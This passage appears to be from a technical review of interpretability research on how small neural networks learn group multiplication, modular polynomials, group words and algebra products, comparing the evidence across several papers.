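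The prediction about the whole network fails for the 50 networks on S_5, which usually learned two irreps and never the six-dimensional one. They had 128 neurons, whereas the theorem requires 1,190, including 432 for the six-dimensional irrep alone. Chughtai and colleagues suspect another cause. Their networks pass each input through an embedding and then a second weight matrix, with no activation function in between. Training tends to give such pairs of matrices few independent directions, which favours learning few irreps.

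The theorem implies that all networks that reach the optimum would use the same irreps, as strong universality requires. The variation between seeds would then come from networks being too narrow, having different activations and penalties, or stopping short of the optimum. This could explain the S_5 results, but no one has tested this by repeating the 50 runs with well over a thousand neurons.

### The irrep that a neuron reaches

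The best solution doesn't determine where a particular neuron ends up. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He et al.) follows the training itself.

They divide training into two stages. In the first, every neuron has a small fixed strength, and only the directions of its three lists of weights change. The logits are therefore close to zero, so the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. The neurons barely affect one another, and each neuron's directions change to increase a quantity called the energy. For modular addition, the energy is, up to scale, the same sum of triple products that determines a neuron's contribution to the margin. For other groups, matrices replace the numbers, and the energy is a sum of traces of their products. In the second stage, the directions are frozen and only the strengths grow, which makes the network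 more confident.

The theorem concerns the first stage, in which each neuron almost surely settles on a small part of a single irrep. Its proof lists every point where the uphill path could stop. Some of the unwanted points can be reached only from starting weights that satisfy exact equalities, which random weights do with probability zero. The other unwanted points are saddles, from which almost any small disturbance leads away.

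In experiments on S_4, He and colleagues found that neurons ended with larger irreps more often, although energy alone would favour small ones. The highest energy that a real irrep of dimension d can reach is proportional to 1/√d, so the sign irrep can reach twice the energy of a four-dimensional one. Their explanation is that larger irreps start with a larger share of the weights, and training amplifies this advantage. A d-dimensional irrep occupies d² dimensions of the space of functions on the group, so a random list of 120 weights on S_5 has on average 30% of its squared size in the six-dimensional irrep, 13% in the standard one and less than 1% in the sign.

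For commutative groups, the selection works as in modular addition. If phases are already aligned and strengths match, the irrep that starts out strongest in a neuron comes to dominate it. Which irrep dominates is random in each neuron, but with many neurons, every non-trivial irrep dominates equally often.

In the limit of infinitely many neurons, the logits of such a network with a shared embedding are 2 for the right answer a + b, 1 for a + a and b + b, and 0 for all other answers, up to a common scale and constant. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the answer 1 scores 2, while 6 (3 + 3) and 3 (5 + 5) each score 1. Neither this result nor the general proof that the network answers every pair correctly covers groups of even order. For non-commutative groups, the paper's evidence is experimental and includes a network that reached 100% accuracy on a group with 21 elements.

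The distance from ordinary training is considerable:

- The network sees the complete table, so there is no test set and no grokking.
- There is no weight decay, which strongly affects both the speed of learning and the final circuit in other experiments.
- The theorem follows an approximate loss for unlimited time, but the bound that ties this path to the path under the real loss grows exponentially, so it is useful only for a limited time.
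- Neurons in the first stage hardly interact, whereas in ordinary training one neuron's progress changes what remains for the others to learn.

The last difference may explain why the selection rule fails on S_5. The rule favours the six-dimensional irrep and puts the sign irrep last, but the 50 networks never learned the six-dimensional irrep and consistently learned the sign irrep first. The theorem is good support for the finding that neurons specialise in one irrep, though it does not predict which irreps an ordinary network will contain.

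### Predicting the embedding before training

Jeong and colleagues try to predict, from the operation table alone, a subspace that should contain the whole embedding after training. Each coordinate of the embedding is a list with one number per group element (120 numbers for S_5), and the predicted subspace should contain all of these lists.

Its building blocks are projectors, matrices that extract the part of a list belonging to one irrep. For an irrep of dimension d with character χ, the projector is

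P = (d/|G|) · Σ χ̄(g) R(g), summed over all group elements g

Here |G| is the number of elements, χ̄ is the complex conjugate of χ, and R(g) is the permutation matrix that moves the entry for x to the position gx. All of this can be calculated from the table. On S_3, for example, the projector for the sign irrep turns the list with 1 for the identity and 0 for the other five elements into a list with 1/6 for each even permutation and −1/6 for each odd one.

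Multiplying a by g on the left and b by h on the right turns the product ab into g(ab)h, which relabels the elements but leaves the task the same. The paper proves that the only projectors that respect this symmetry on both sides are sums of the projectors for complete irreps. It then requires the chosen irreps to be jointly faithful, because otherwise some elements would share an embedding, and picks the faithful set with the smallest total dimension.

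On S_5, most of the selection comes from the last step, choosing the smallest set. S_5 has seven irreps, counting the trivial one, so the symmetry leaves 128 possible sets. Faithfulness removes only the four that contain nothing besides the trivial and sign irreps. Of the remaining 124, the two smallest sets have sixteen dimensions each, and one contains only the standard irrep while the other contains only its sign-multiplied version. Neither the theorem nor the task requires a network to choose the smallest set.

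The prediction held for most networks. In all twenty freely trained runs, the embedding favoured the same one of the two irreps, which earlier work had linked to the coset circuit. The median share of the embedding in that irrep's sixteen dimensions was only 54.5% when test accuracy reached 95%, against 90.5% at the end of training, so the networks generalised well before their embeddings had concentrated there. In eight runs, the embedding never came close to doing so. On S_5, the embedding therefore usually concentrates in the smallest faithful subspace, but a network can solve the task with much of its embedding elsewhere.

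The theory doesn't predict which of the two tied irreps will win, and Jeong and colleagues leave the reason open. A plausible explanation is again that the rho-set circuit needs fewer neurons for the standard irrep. The preference is also easy to overturn. Each irrep holds 13.3% of the starting embedding by chance. When the researchers raised the share of the irrep that usually loses to 15%, it won in three of ten runs, and at 18% it won in all ten.

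They could also predict how long training takes from the share α of the starting embedding that lies in the predicted subspace. Before looking at the data, they registered five candidate formulas. The best fit was

training steps = t₀ + C · α^(−p)

where t₀, C and p are constants fitted to the runs. Fitted only to networks whose starting embeddings had been rotated towards the subspace, this formula gave 63,158 steps for ordinary networks, whose actual median was 64,050. It is less successful as a general law, because the exponent p was 3.2 on one set of seeds and 4.4 on another. It also describes the median and not the sixfold spread between individual runs.

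The rotation also has a causal effect during training. Rotating the embedding towards the subspace at step 5,000 shortened the delay by a factor of 2.2, and rotating it at step 30,000 shortened the delay by a factor of 1.4. Rotating the starting embedding towards a random subspace of the same size had no effect.

At step 10,000, the sign irrep accounted for 96% of the part of the logits that follows the group structure. On its own, it can never take accuracy above 1/60, because it reveals only whether the product is an even or odd permutation, which leaves 60 candidates. A network that looks stuck during the delay may already use a group feature that is too coarse to solve the task. A researcher who compares operations in the middle of training could mistake this stage for the final circuit.

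### Products of more than two elements

The operation also stays the same when a network multiplies a longer sequence, such as abcd instead of ab. Because group multiplication is associative, the network can compute abcd as ((ab)c)d or (ab)(cd). It can also try to combine all four elements at once. Chughtai and colleagues expected that even abc would require two ReLU layers, one for each matrix multiplication.

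Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, show that a single hidden layer can be enough to learn the product of k group elements, but its width has to grow exponentially with k for the network to learn the task perfectly. Their two-layer network uses a degree-k polynomial as its activation function. They prove that, starting from weights close to zero, it learns the product one irrep at a time, so the irreps remain the features when the sequence gets longer.

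The reason is easiest to see with ordinary numbers. Two squaring neurons can multiply two numbers. With three numbers, cubing neurons can use the identity

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³

which takes four neurons. Each further number doubles the count, because the formula needs every combination of signs. A network that multiplies matrices needs such products for many combinations of entries.

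Deeper networks can avoid this growth. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network that multiplies elements into a running product one at a time, and a multilayer network that multiplies neighbouring pairs in parallel. For eight elements, the multilayer network forms four products, then two, then one, so it needs three rounds. These constructions prove that efficient solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

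The order in which the two-layer network learns the irreps depends on how the experimenter encodes the group elements. Marchetti and colleagues represent each element by a rearranged copy of one fixed list of numbers, and the strength of each irrep in that list determines the order. With one-hot inputs, the list has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The coefficient for every irrep is then an identity matrix, so the encoding does not favor any irrep over another of the same dimension. Using one-hot inputs could therefore account for some of the variation in the order of learning.

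The closest evidence for language models is in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, where Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned transformers to work out the arrangement of a set of objects after a sequence of permutations. They found two mechanisms. Some models combined the permutations hierarchically, much like the pairwise scheme above. Others first computed the parity of the whole sequence, which rules out half of the arrangements, and then used a similar hierarchical method to find the right one among the rest. Models with the first mechanism tended to learn faster and generalise better.

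Parity is the sign irrep, so these models do contain one representation-based feature. As in the small S_5 networks, it is an easy partial solution that cannot identify the answer alone. The evidence does not show that the models also use the larger irreps. A hierarchical method determines which permutations the model combines at each layer, but a layer could combine two permutations by multiplying matrices, checking cosets or looking up stored results. Finding that language models compose permutations in pairs therefore does not establish that they use the representation circuit.

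## Modular polynomials: spectra, frozen parts and failures to generalise

A modular polynomial combines two numbers by additions and multiplications modulo p, as in a² + b² or ab + b. A few polynomials are relabelled addition or multiplication, but most follow no group law, so group theory doesn't predict which circuit a network should learn. Furuta and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test on them. They trained one-layer transformers on 35 operations modulo 97, with three random seeds each, for up to 300,000 steps. By default, they trained on 30% of each operation's table. They measured the spectra of the weights, and they froze parts of a network trained on one operation to see whether those parts would work for another.

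### Two measures of a spectrum

Modulo 97 there are 48 frequencies. At frequency k, the cosine wave has one coefficient in each of the embedding's 128 dimensions. Let C_k be the length of this list of coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squares), and S_k the same for the sine wave. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) and Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) are then

FFD = ( number of k with C_k > ½·max C + number of k with S_k > ½·max S ) / (2 × 48)

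FCR = average over k of the smaller of C_k/S_k and S_k/C_k

Here are two made-up spectra with five frequencies each.

| C_1 to C_5 | S_1 to S_5 | FFD | FCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 8, 1 | 8, 1, 1, 10, 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 10, 8, 10, 8, 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 |

In the first spectrum, two cosines and two sines exceed 5, half the largest value, so FFD is 4/10. The five ratios are 0.8, 1, 1, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.92. In the second, every sine counts towards FFD even though all are weak, because the formula compares sines only with the largest sine. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.25, so FCR is low.

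The first spectrum resembles that of addition and the second that of multiplication. A random embedding has nearly equal coefficients, so both measures start close to 1, and a fall in either indicates some structure. Furuta and colleagues found that one or both fell at about the time the network generalised. This agreement in timing depends partly on the threshold of one half. With a lower threshold, FFD fell only after test accuracy had risen, and with a higher one it fell too early.

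FCR is also limited because it weights every frequency equally, however faint. If a network used four frequencies out of 48 and had no sines at those four, FCR would fall by only about 0.08.

### Polynomials that generalise

For sums of powers, a^n + b^n, the embedding behaved as in multiplication on both measures, while the neuron-to-logit matrix was sparse as in addition. Furuta and colleagues describe such networks as a superposition of the representations for elementary arithmetic. Gromov's explicit weights for operations of the form F(f(a) + g(b)) suggest a simpler explanation. For a² + b², the input weights are waves in a² instead of a. Modulo 7, for example, cos(2πa²/7) takes the values 1, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22, −0.22, −0.90 and 0.62 for a = 0 to 6. The values for a and −a agree, so the wave has no sine components, and the same is true of sin(2πa²/7). Neither wave has a flat spectrum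 alone, but by a standard result on Gauss sums the two together do, as do the cosine and sine of one multiplicative frequency. The output weights are ordinary waves because the answer is the sum itself. The embedding therefore looks like that of multiplication, even though computing a² + b² does not require multiplying a by b.

This also largely explains why Furuta and colleagues found that FCR fell more when the exponent n was even and FFD fell more when it was odd. Any even power leaves only cosines, as a² does. With an odd power above 1, both sines and cosines appear and their sizes vary across frequencies, so some drop below half the maximum.

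For (a + b)^n, the pattern is reversed. The embedding is sparse, as it is for addition, and the neuron-to-logit matrix is dense. This fits the same form if the inputs use ordinary waves and the output weights depend on the nth roots of c.

Both measures fell for ab + b, which Furuta and colleagues took as a sign that the model used addition and multiplication together. But ab + b equals (a + 1)b, so it is multiplication with a + 1 as the first input. A shared embedding then needs waves in log a and in log(a + 1). Shifting a wave by one place turns its cosine at additive frequency j into a mixture of a cosine and a sine, in the proportions cos(2πj/97) and sin(2πj/97). Suppose the embedding holds both sets of waves at equal strength in separate dimensions, and the unshifted waves consist only of cosines. FFD is then 0.83 and FCR is 0.56, both well below 1, even though there are no waves in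 a + b.

The amount of data these operations need supports the earlier explanation of why 2a + b failed. The polynomial ab + a + b, which is multiplication with both inputs renamed in the same way, generalised from 30% of the table. ab + b, which renames only one input, reached 6.1% accuracy at 30% and 9.7% at 40%, and generalised at 50%.

### Polynomials that resist training

Four polynomials gave the networks much more trouble. The table shows the best test accuracy at each training fraction.

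| Training fraction | a² + ab + b² | a² + ab + b² + a | a³ + ab | a³ + ab² + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 17% | 14% | 13% |
| 0.8 | Generalised | 42% | 16% | 15% |
| 0.9 | Generalised | 67% | Generalised | 18% |

Furuta and colleagues call these polynomials non-factorisable, meaning that the polynomials are not built from powers of a + b or a − b. Two of them do factorise in the ordinary sense, since a³ + ab = a(a² + b) and a² + ab + b² ≡ (a − 35b)(a − 61b) modulo 97.

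A better description is that they don't have the form F(f(a) + g(b)). The polynomial a² + ab + b², for example, can't be written this way. No two rows or two columns of its table are alike, so f and g would have to be one-to-one. Every column would then contain the same answers in a different order. But the column for b = 0 contains only squares, while the column for b = 1 contains 7 (from a = 2), which is not a square modulo 97.

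The figures for a² + ab + b² are weak evidence of partial learning, because a network that memorised its examples and ignored the order of the inputs would score almost as well. Swapping a and b leaves the answer unchanged, so such a network would get a held-out pair right whenever the pair's mirror image was in the training set. The chance of that equals the training fraction, and the figures stay within four to seven points of it.

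Furuta and colleagues also checked whether some answers are too common or too rare in the tables for the hard polynomials. The distributions of answers in the training and test sets differed no more for these polynomials than for those on which models generalised.

The spectra of the hard polynomials showed no clear pattern. For a² + ab + b², FFD did not change during training, the embedding was not sparse, and the logits were appreciably large only near the constant component.

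### Whether another basis would reveal a pattern

The spectrum of multiplication was dense because of the additive basis, and the same could be true here. The spectrum of a network that has not generalised can't settle this, because a network that has only memorised its examples probably has no general circuit in any basis. It would be better to examine the networks that did generalise, which were trained on 80% of the table for a² + ab + b² and 90% for a³ + ab.

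Reordering the symbols would not be enough even there. To use logarithms on (a − 35b)(a − 61b), a network must first compute the two factors, each of which depends on both inputs. The embedding handles one symbol at a time, so waves in log(a − 35b) cannot appear in it under any ordering. A researcher would have to look for them in the activity of the neurons over all input pairs. Nguyen names polynomials as a next step for the method of matching the basis to the operation, but none of the later papers discussed here has applied the method to them.

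### Training on several operations at once

Furuta and colleagues also trained single networks on mixtures of operations, with a symbol between a and b to indicate the operation. Networks trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication together generalised on all three, but 30% of each table was no longer enough. Multiplication improved most slowly. The embedding combined a few strong frequencies, as in addition, with cosines at all frequencies, as in multiplication.

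Some mixtures helped. When a network learned a² + ab + b² alongside a² + b² and (a + b)², it generalised on all three from 30% of each table. Furuta and colleagues suggest that the three operations need the same representations. There is also a more direct connection, which they do not mention:

2(a² + ab + b²) = (a + b)² + (a² + b²)

The two easy operations supply the parts of the hard one, so the network may combine their results instead of finding a circuit that would work for a² + ab + b² alone. Either way, a one-layer transformer can compute this polynomial, so its failure at 30% in isolation is due to training. Mixing (a + b)³ with a³ + ab or with a³ + ab² + b also raised accuracy on the hard polynomial, but the improvement levelled off before the network generalised.

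### Freezing part of a network

In the freezing experiments, the researchers train a donor network on one operation until it generalises. They then copy either its embedding or its core (the attention and neuron layers) into a new network and freeze that part. They start the rest of the new network from random weights and train it on another operation.

An addition embedding sped up training on subtraction, and vice versa. A multiplication embedding hindered training on addition and subtraction, and their embeddings hindered training on multiplication. In some of these combinations the network failed even when trained on 90% of the table.

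Furuta and colleagues also froze random embeddings, and networks still learned all three operations. So a trained embedding for the wrong operation can be worse than a random one. Later layers can extract any function of the symbol from the random embedding by a linear map, because it has 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions. A trained embedding may hold only five of the 48 additive frequencies. The cosine and sine of a multiplicative frequency are together spread evenly over all 48, so such an embedding captures about a tenth of their combined squared size. An embedding test therefore measures whether the waves an operation needs are available, and it can fail between addition and multiplication even though both use the same Fourier circuit after relabelling.

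*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) found a similar effect with embeddings that were not taken from a donor model. Writing the numbers in binary removed the sharp delay before generalisation on modular addition, but not on multiplication. Binary digits encode the usual order of the numbers, which is the relevant order only for addition.

The results for the cores were different. A core trained on addition sped up learning of multiplication, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the two operations share a method, because the frozen layers had to be useful for the new task. Networks with an addition or multiplication core did not learn subtraction, and a subtraction core did not help with addition or multiplication.

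A subtraction core failed even when reused for subtraction. A solution exists in this case, because the donor's own embedding and output weights would complete the network. Training did not find those weights or any equivalent, even though the donor and the new network had the same random seed. A failed core transfer therefore cannot show that two operations need different algorithms, but Furuta and colleagues drew that conclusion for addition and subtraction. The subtraction network's lopsided output weights support a difference between the two algorithms, but the failed transfers add little to that evidence.

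The next table gives the smallest training fraction at which networks learned some of the polynomials with each frozen part. A dash means they failed even at 0.9.

| Target | From scratch | Addition embedding | Addition core | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication core | Subtraction core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ab + b | 0.5 | – | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
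| (a + b)² | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| (a + b)³ | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | – | – | – |
| a² + ab + b² | 0.8 | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | – | – |
| a³ + ab | 0.9 | – | – | – | – | – |

For the two relabelled operations, 2a + b and ab + b, the cores of addition and multiplication are interchangeable, as the discrete logarithm would suggest. But each embedding helps only with its own kind of operation.

Furuta and colleagues conclude that transfer to polynomials of higher degree is rare. The failures in the table are weak evidence for this because they include (a + b)³, which should need little more than addition with a new readout. An addition core never learned it, though the same core learned (a + b)² from 30% of the table. There are also a few small gains, such as the drop from 0.8 to 0.7 for a² + ab + b² with a multiplication embedding.

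In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) copied more combinations of parts from a network trained on a + b modulo 113 into networks learning 2a + b modulo 113. The copied parts only provided starting values and were trained further. Jia used 20% of the table for training, ran 12 seeds per combination, and recorded when each network reached a lasting validation accuracy of at least 90%.

| Parts copied | Runs that got there in 30,000 steps | Mean steps |
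|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Core | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Output weights | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and output weights | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Core and output weights | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

(Unfinished runs count as 30,000 steps.) Copying the core alone did not help, but copying it with the output weights sped up training further. The core evidently contained something useful that training could not exploit in the time available when the rest of the network was randomly initialised. This supports the same caution about failed core transfers. It is consistent with the success of the frozen addition core on 2a + b in the earlier experiments, which allowed ten times as many steps and used more data. In two-layer networks, the embedding was harder to do without. Only 2 of 12 runs reached 95% within 10,000 steps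 when just the core and output weights were copied, compared with 12 of 12 when the embedding and output weights were copied.

A linear readout is a stricter test, because nothing after the frozen part can build a new circuit. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze encoders trained on addition and trained a linear probe to predict a − b from their output. Late in training, the probe did better on networks that had generalised on addition than on those that had not. The paper does not establish why. The probe may be using a by-product of addition, since the pizza formula contains the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. It could then do well even if the network contained no subtraction circuit.

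### Networks assembled from experts

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi and colleagues wrote down weights that compute the hard polynomials, rather than training a network to learn them. Their network has one multiplication expert for each term of the polynomial and one addition expert that combines the terms.

Take 2a⁴b + a²b² + 3ab³ modulo 97 with a = 2 and b = 3. The network works as follows:

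1. Three multiplication experts compute a⁴b = 48, a²b² = 36 and ab³ = 54. Each is a two-layer network with waves in the logarithms of a and b. The exponents are part of its input weights, so the expert for a⁴b uses waves in 4·log a and log b.
2. A softmax sharpens each result. It multiplies the expert's outputs by about 100 and turns them into shares that add up to 1, so nearly all of the total goes to the right number. The result is close to a one-hot vector, which is what the next expert expects as input.
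3. The addition expert computes 2·48 + 36 + 3·54 = 294, which is 3 modulo 97. The coefficients 2, 1 and 3 multiply the frequencies in its input weights.

The addition expert combines three inputs, so its neurons cube their input instead of squaring it. As in the two-input networks, the unwanted terms in the expansion cancel if there are enough neurons. But the number of unwanted terms grows exponentially with the number of terms in the polynomial, and so does the width the expert needs.

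The network got every pair right for three polynomials, each modulo 97 and modulo 23, with 500 neurons in each multiplication expert and 2,000 in the addition expert. According to Doshi and colleagues, ordinary training fails on all three. Modulo 97, the network has 3,500 neurons for 9,409 pairs, so it is more compact than a lookup table with one neuron per pair.

The construction shows that a network made of Fourier circuits can compute these polynomials, but not that training would produce such a network. Doshi and colleagues suggest training the experts separately on multiplication and addition and then joining them, but they leave this to future work. Even if this worked, whoever chose the experts would already have split the polynomial into terms, which is arguably the hard part.

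### Learnable and non-learnable polynomials

The hypothesis that networks reach 100% test accuracy on polynomials of the form F(f(a) + g(b)) comes from the same paper. Its weaker version covers two-layer networks trained with common methods, and the stronger one extends to transformers and other standard networks without pre-training.

Doshi and colleagues tested this distinction by training networks of 5,000 squaring neurons on half of each table. They paired three polynomials of this form with versions that have one extra term.

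| Polynomial | Test accuracy modulo 97 | Test accuracy modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4a + b²)³ + ab | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | 72.3% | 2.6% |

The formulas within each pair are very similar, but their results differ sharply. Repeated rows can explain the 72.3%, which seems to contradict this pattern. The last polynomial uses a only through its cube, so modulo 97 its rows for a, 35a and 61a are identical, as in a³ + 2b. A held-out cell in such a row has a 1 − 0.5², or 75%, chance that at least one of its two copies is in the training half, so a network that memorised its cells and treated identical rows alike would score about 75%. Modulo 23, different numbers have different cubes, so there are no copies, and the accuracy falls to 2.6%.

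Both hypotheses predict only that polynomials of this form will generalise, although the paper presents them as a division into learnable and non-learnable polynomials. In the results of Furuta and colleagues, 2a + b failed when trained on 30% and 40% of the table, and accuracy on (a − b)⁴ stayed between 85% and 92% until the training fraction reached 70%, so the prediction needs the condition "with enough data". Two polynomials without this form, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, also generalised at high training fractions. The form is therefore a good guide to which polynomials are easy to learn, but not to the limit of what networks can learn.

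The two-layer networks of Doshi and colleagues fitted all their training examples on the hard polynomials but got the held-out ones wrong, so their failure was not a limit on what they could represent. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) analyses a small model that does have such a limit, and the limit is exact. Each input is a point on the unit circle, ω^a or ω^b with ω = e^(2πi/p), and each neuron raises a weighted sum of the two points to the power k. Expanding the power shows that the output is always a combination of k + 1 functions, which for k = 2 are ω^(2a), ω^(a+b) and ω^(2b). The model can therefore output the answer to addition, ω^(a+b), but no choice of weights gives ω^(ab), the answer to multiplication. On tasks it cannot represent, its training loss stays above a fixed bound.

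It is less clear whether extra layers help ordinary training. *Learning words in groups* (2025) credits Gromov with showing that deeper networks can learn general two-variable polynomials with the right depth and width. But *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, which Gromov co-wrote a year after his own paper, states that deeper networks and transformers had also failed to solve them.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that the obstacle lies in training, in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*. They deliberately chose functions outside the proposed class, such as (a₁ + … + a₁₆)² + a₁ modulo 257, and trained four-layer transformers on them. They added many training examples in which most inputs are zero, represented numbers as points on a circle, and penalised predictions near the circle's centre. The networks got 95.1%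 to 96.2% of test examples exactly right on three such functions.

These networks were given the circle, so their success is not evidence that training discovers it. For the scalar product a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, however, Saxena and colleagues used ordinary learned embeddings. Modulo 97, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the mixture of easy and hard examples and about 2% when the training inputs were uniformly random. The scalar product is also outside the proposed class, and whether the networks learned it depended on the choice of training examples. But modulo 3,329, accuracy was only 3% even with the mixture.

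## Operations that are not groups

Some non-group operations may still follow a short rule, while others may follow no rule that anyone could infer from part of the table. A network's failure on an operation reveals something about the network only when there is a rule to find.

Researchers have tested networks on expressions built from a group's multiplication, on products of vectors, and on tables in which no symbol repeats within a row or column.

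### Words built from a group

A word is an expression that multiplies copies of a, b and their inverses, such as aba. Two common words are conjugation, aba⁻¹, and the commutator, aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which equals the identity e exactly when ab = ba. In a commutative group, aba⁻¹ is just b and every commutator is e.

Conjugation and the commutator are more interesting in a non-commutative group than in a commutative one, but neither is a group operation. Conjugating e by any element gives e, so in the table of aba⁻¹ the column for b = e contains only e, instead of each element once. The commutator in S_5 gives e for 840 of the 14,400 pairs, whereas a group table of that size contains each symbol only 120 times.

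*Learning words in groups* represents such an operation as a word tensor, a three-dimensional array with a 1 at position (a, b, c) if the word maps a and b to c, and a 0 everywhere else. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms of the form x(a)·y(b)·z(c) that add up to the array, where x, y and z are lists with one number per group element.

In a simplified network called the Hadamard model, the rank is the number of neurons needed to reproduce the tensor exactly. Each neuron multiplies a weight for a by a weight for b, then multiplies the product by a third weight for each answer c, so it contributes exactly one term. A lookup table needs one neuron per pair, or n² for a group of order n, so a low rank means a much smaller network is enough. Twice as many neurons that square their inputs can also reproduce the tensor.

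To bound the rank, the paper works out which irreps a neuron has to combine in its three sets of weights. For ordinary multiplication, all three sets use the same irrep. A repeated letter changes this, because the network then needs products of two matrix entries of the same element, and these products split into other irreps. On a cyclic group, cos²(wa) = ½ + ½·cos(2wa), so squaring a wave of frequency k produces frequencies 0 and 2k. A group's fusion rules (the combinatorial part of its fusion algebra) list the irreps that appear in products of entries from two given irreps.

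The resulting theorem uses only the number of times each letter or its inverse appears in the word. If a and a⁻¹ appear n times in total, then for the part of the answer that belongs to an irrep ζ, the weights for a can use only irreps that appear in a product of n copies of ζ. The same holds for b, with its own count.

For example, modulo n, the word a²b is 2a + b. The letter b occurs once, so its waves have the answer's frequency k. The letter a occurs twice, so the theorem allows frequencies 0 and 2k. The circuit needs only 2k, the doubled frequency that is hard to get from a shared embedding. The theorem's list includes every frequency the circuit needs but can also include unnecessary ones.

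For conjugation in S_4, the letter count leaves 13 of the 125 possible combinations of irreps. One of them combines the trivial irrep for a with the sign irrep for both b and the answer aba⁻¹, because b and aba⁻¹ always have the same sign.

Grouping the remaining combinations into blocks gives an upper limit on the rank. In the table, D_8 is the 16-element symmetry group of a regular octagon, and M_5(2) is a non-commutative group with 32 elements.

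| Word | Group | Neurons in a lookup table | Upper limit on the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| aba or a²b | S_4 | 576 | 342 |
| aba or a²b | D_8 | 256 | 52 |
| aba or a²b | M_5(2) | 1,024 | 152 |
| aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ | S_4 | 576 | 446 |
| aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ | D_8 | 256 | 40 |
| aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹ | M_5(2) | 1,024 | 48 |

### The circuits for words

To see whether training finds these combinations, the researchers trained Hadamard networks on complete tables and measured how much of each neuron's weights lay in each irrep. The weights formed clear blocks. For aba on S_4, some neurons combined the two three-dimensional irreps in their weights for b and c, and used all the irreps except the sign for a. Others used only the two-dimensional irrep for b and c. The blocks matched an arrangement that is minimal according to the theory in eight of nine cases, all except the eleven-letter word on S_4.

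This result extends the finding that each neuron uses only one irrep. It does not establish a full circuit, because the blocks show which irreps a neuron combines but not how the neurons together compute the answer. The evidence comes from patterns in the weights, without ablations, and is clearest in the Hadamard model, where multiplication is built in. ReLU networks showed similar but noisier blocks, often in a slightly different arrangement.

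The limits on the rank are also loose. A Hadamard network with 64 neurons learned aba on S_4 with a loss of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, although the theory guarantees a solution only with 342 neurons.

The same approach gives a sharper result for ordinary multiplication. The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, and Strassen's algorithm takes seven. Some runs of a Hadamard network confined to a single irrep reached a very low loss as soon as the width matched the theoretical value, which is seven neurons for a real two-dimensional irrep. Chughtai and colleagues had suspected that their S_5 network used a scheme of this kind. This result shows that gradient descent can find one, at least in a network whose neurons multiply.

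### How much the networks generalise on words

The paper claims that a sufficiently wide two-layer network can learn any word in any finite group. Its runs on partial tables cover a²b, aba and the eleven-letter word on D_8, S_4 and M_5(2). Only the general theorem covers conjugation and the commutator, which Jeong and colleagues used for training.

Some of these tables are much easier than their formulas look. On D_8, the eleven-letter word depends only slightly on b. The result is a³ if a is a rotation and a if a is a reflection, with a half-turn added when b is a rotation by an odd number of eighths of a circle. The table's sixteen columns therefore take only two distinct forms, one appearing four times and the other twelve. This is also why the limit on the rank is lower for this word than for aba.

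Networks trained on 60% of this table reached a median test accuracy of 100%. But memorising would do nearly as well, as with the repeated rows of some modular polynomials. Every held-out cell has at least three exact copies, and the chance that at least one of three is in the training set is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%.

The runs on aba in S_4 are better evidence, because no two rows or columns of that table are the same. Networks with 64 squaring neurons, trained on 70% of the table, reached a median test accuracy of 98.0%, and the best of the twenty runs reached 100%. A network can therefore generalise on a word that is not a group operation, even when its table has no repeated rows or columns.

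### Products that may lack every group property

An algebra is a set of vectors with a product that is linear in each factor, so that u(v + v′) = uv + uv′ and (u + u′)v = uv + u′v. The product need not be associative or commutative, or have an identity. In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) trained networks on such products modulo a prime.

The structure tensor of an algebra lists the products of all pairs of basis vectors, which determine every other product. For the complex numbers modulo 7, the basis vectors are 1 and i, and the tensor has eight entries. One entry is the coefficient of 1 in i², which is 6 because −1 equals 6 modulo 7.

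| Product | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 · 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 · i | 0 | 1 |
| i · 1 | 0 | 1 |
| i · i | 6 | 0 |

To multiply 2 + 3i by 4 + 5i, expand the brackets and look up the four products:

8·(1·1) + 10·(1·i) + 12·(i·1) + 15·(i·i) = 8 + 10i + 12i + 90 = 98 + 22i

Modulo 7, this is i. Each of the eight entries can take seven values, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible tensors, each defining a different product on the same 49 vectors. The network receives each vector as a single symbol, without its coordinates, and has to fill in a 49 × 49 table.

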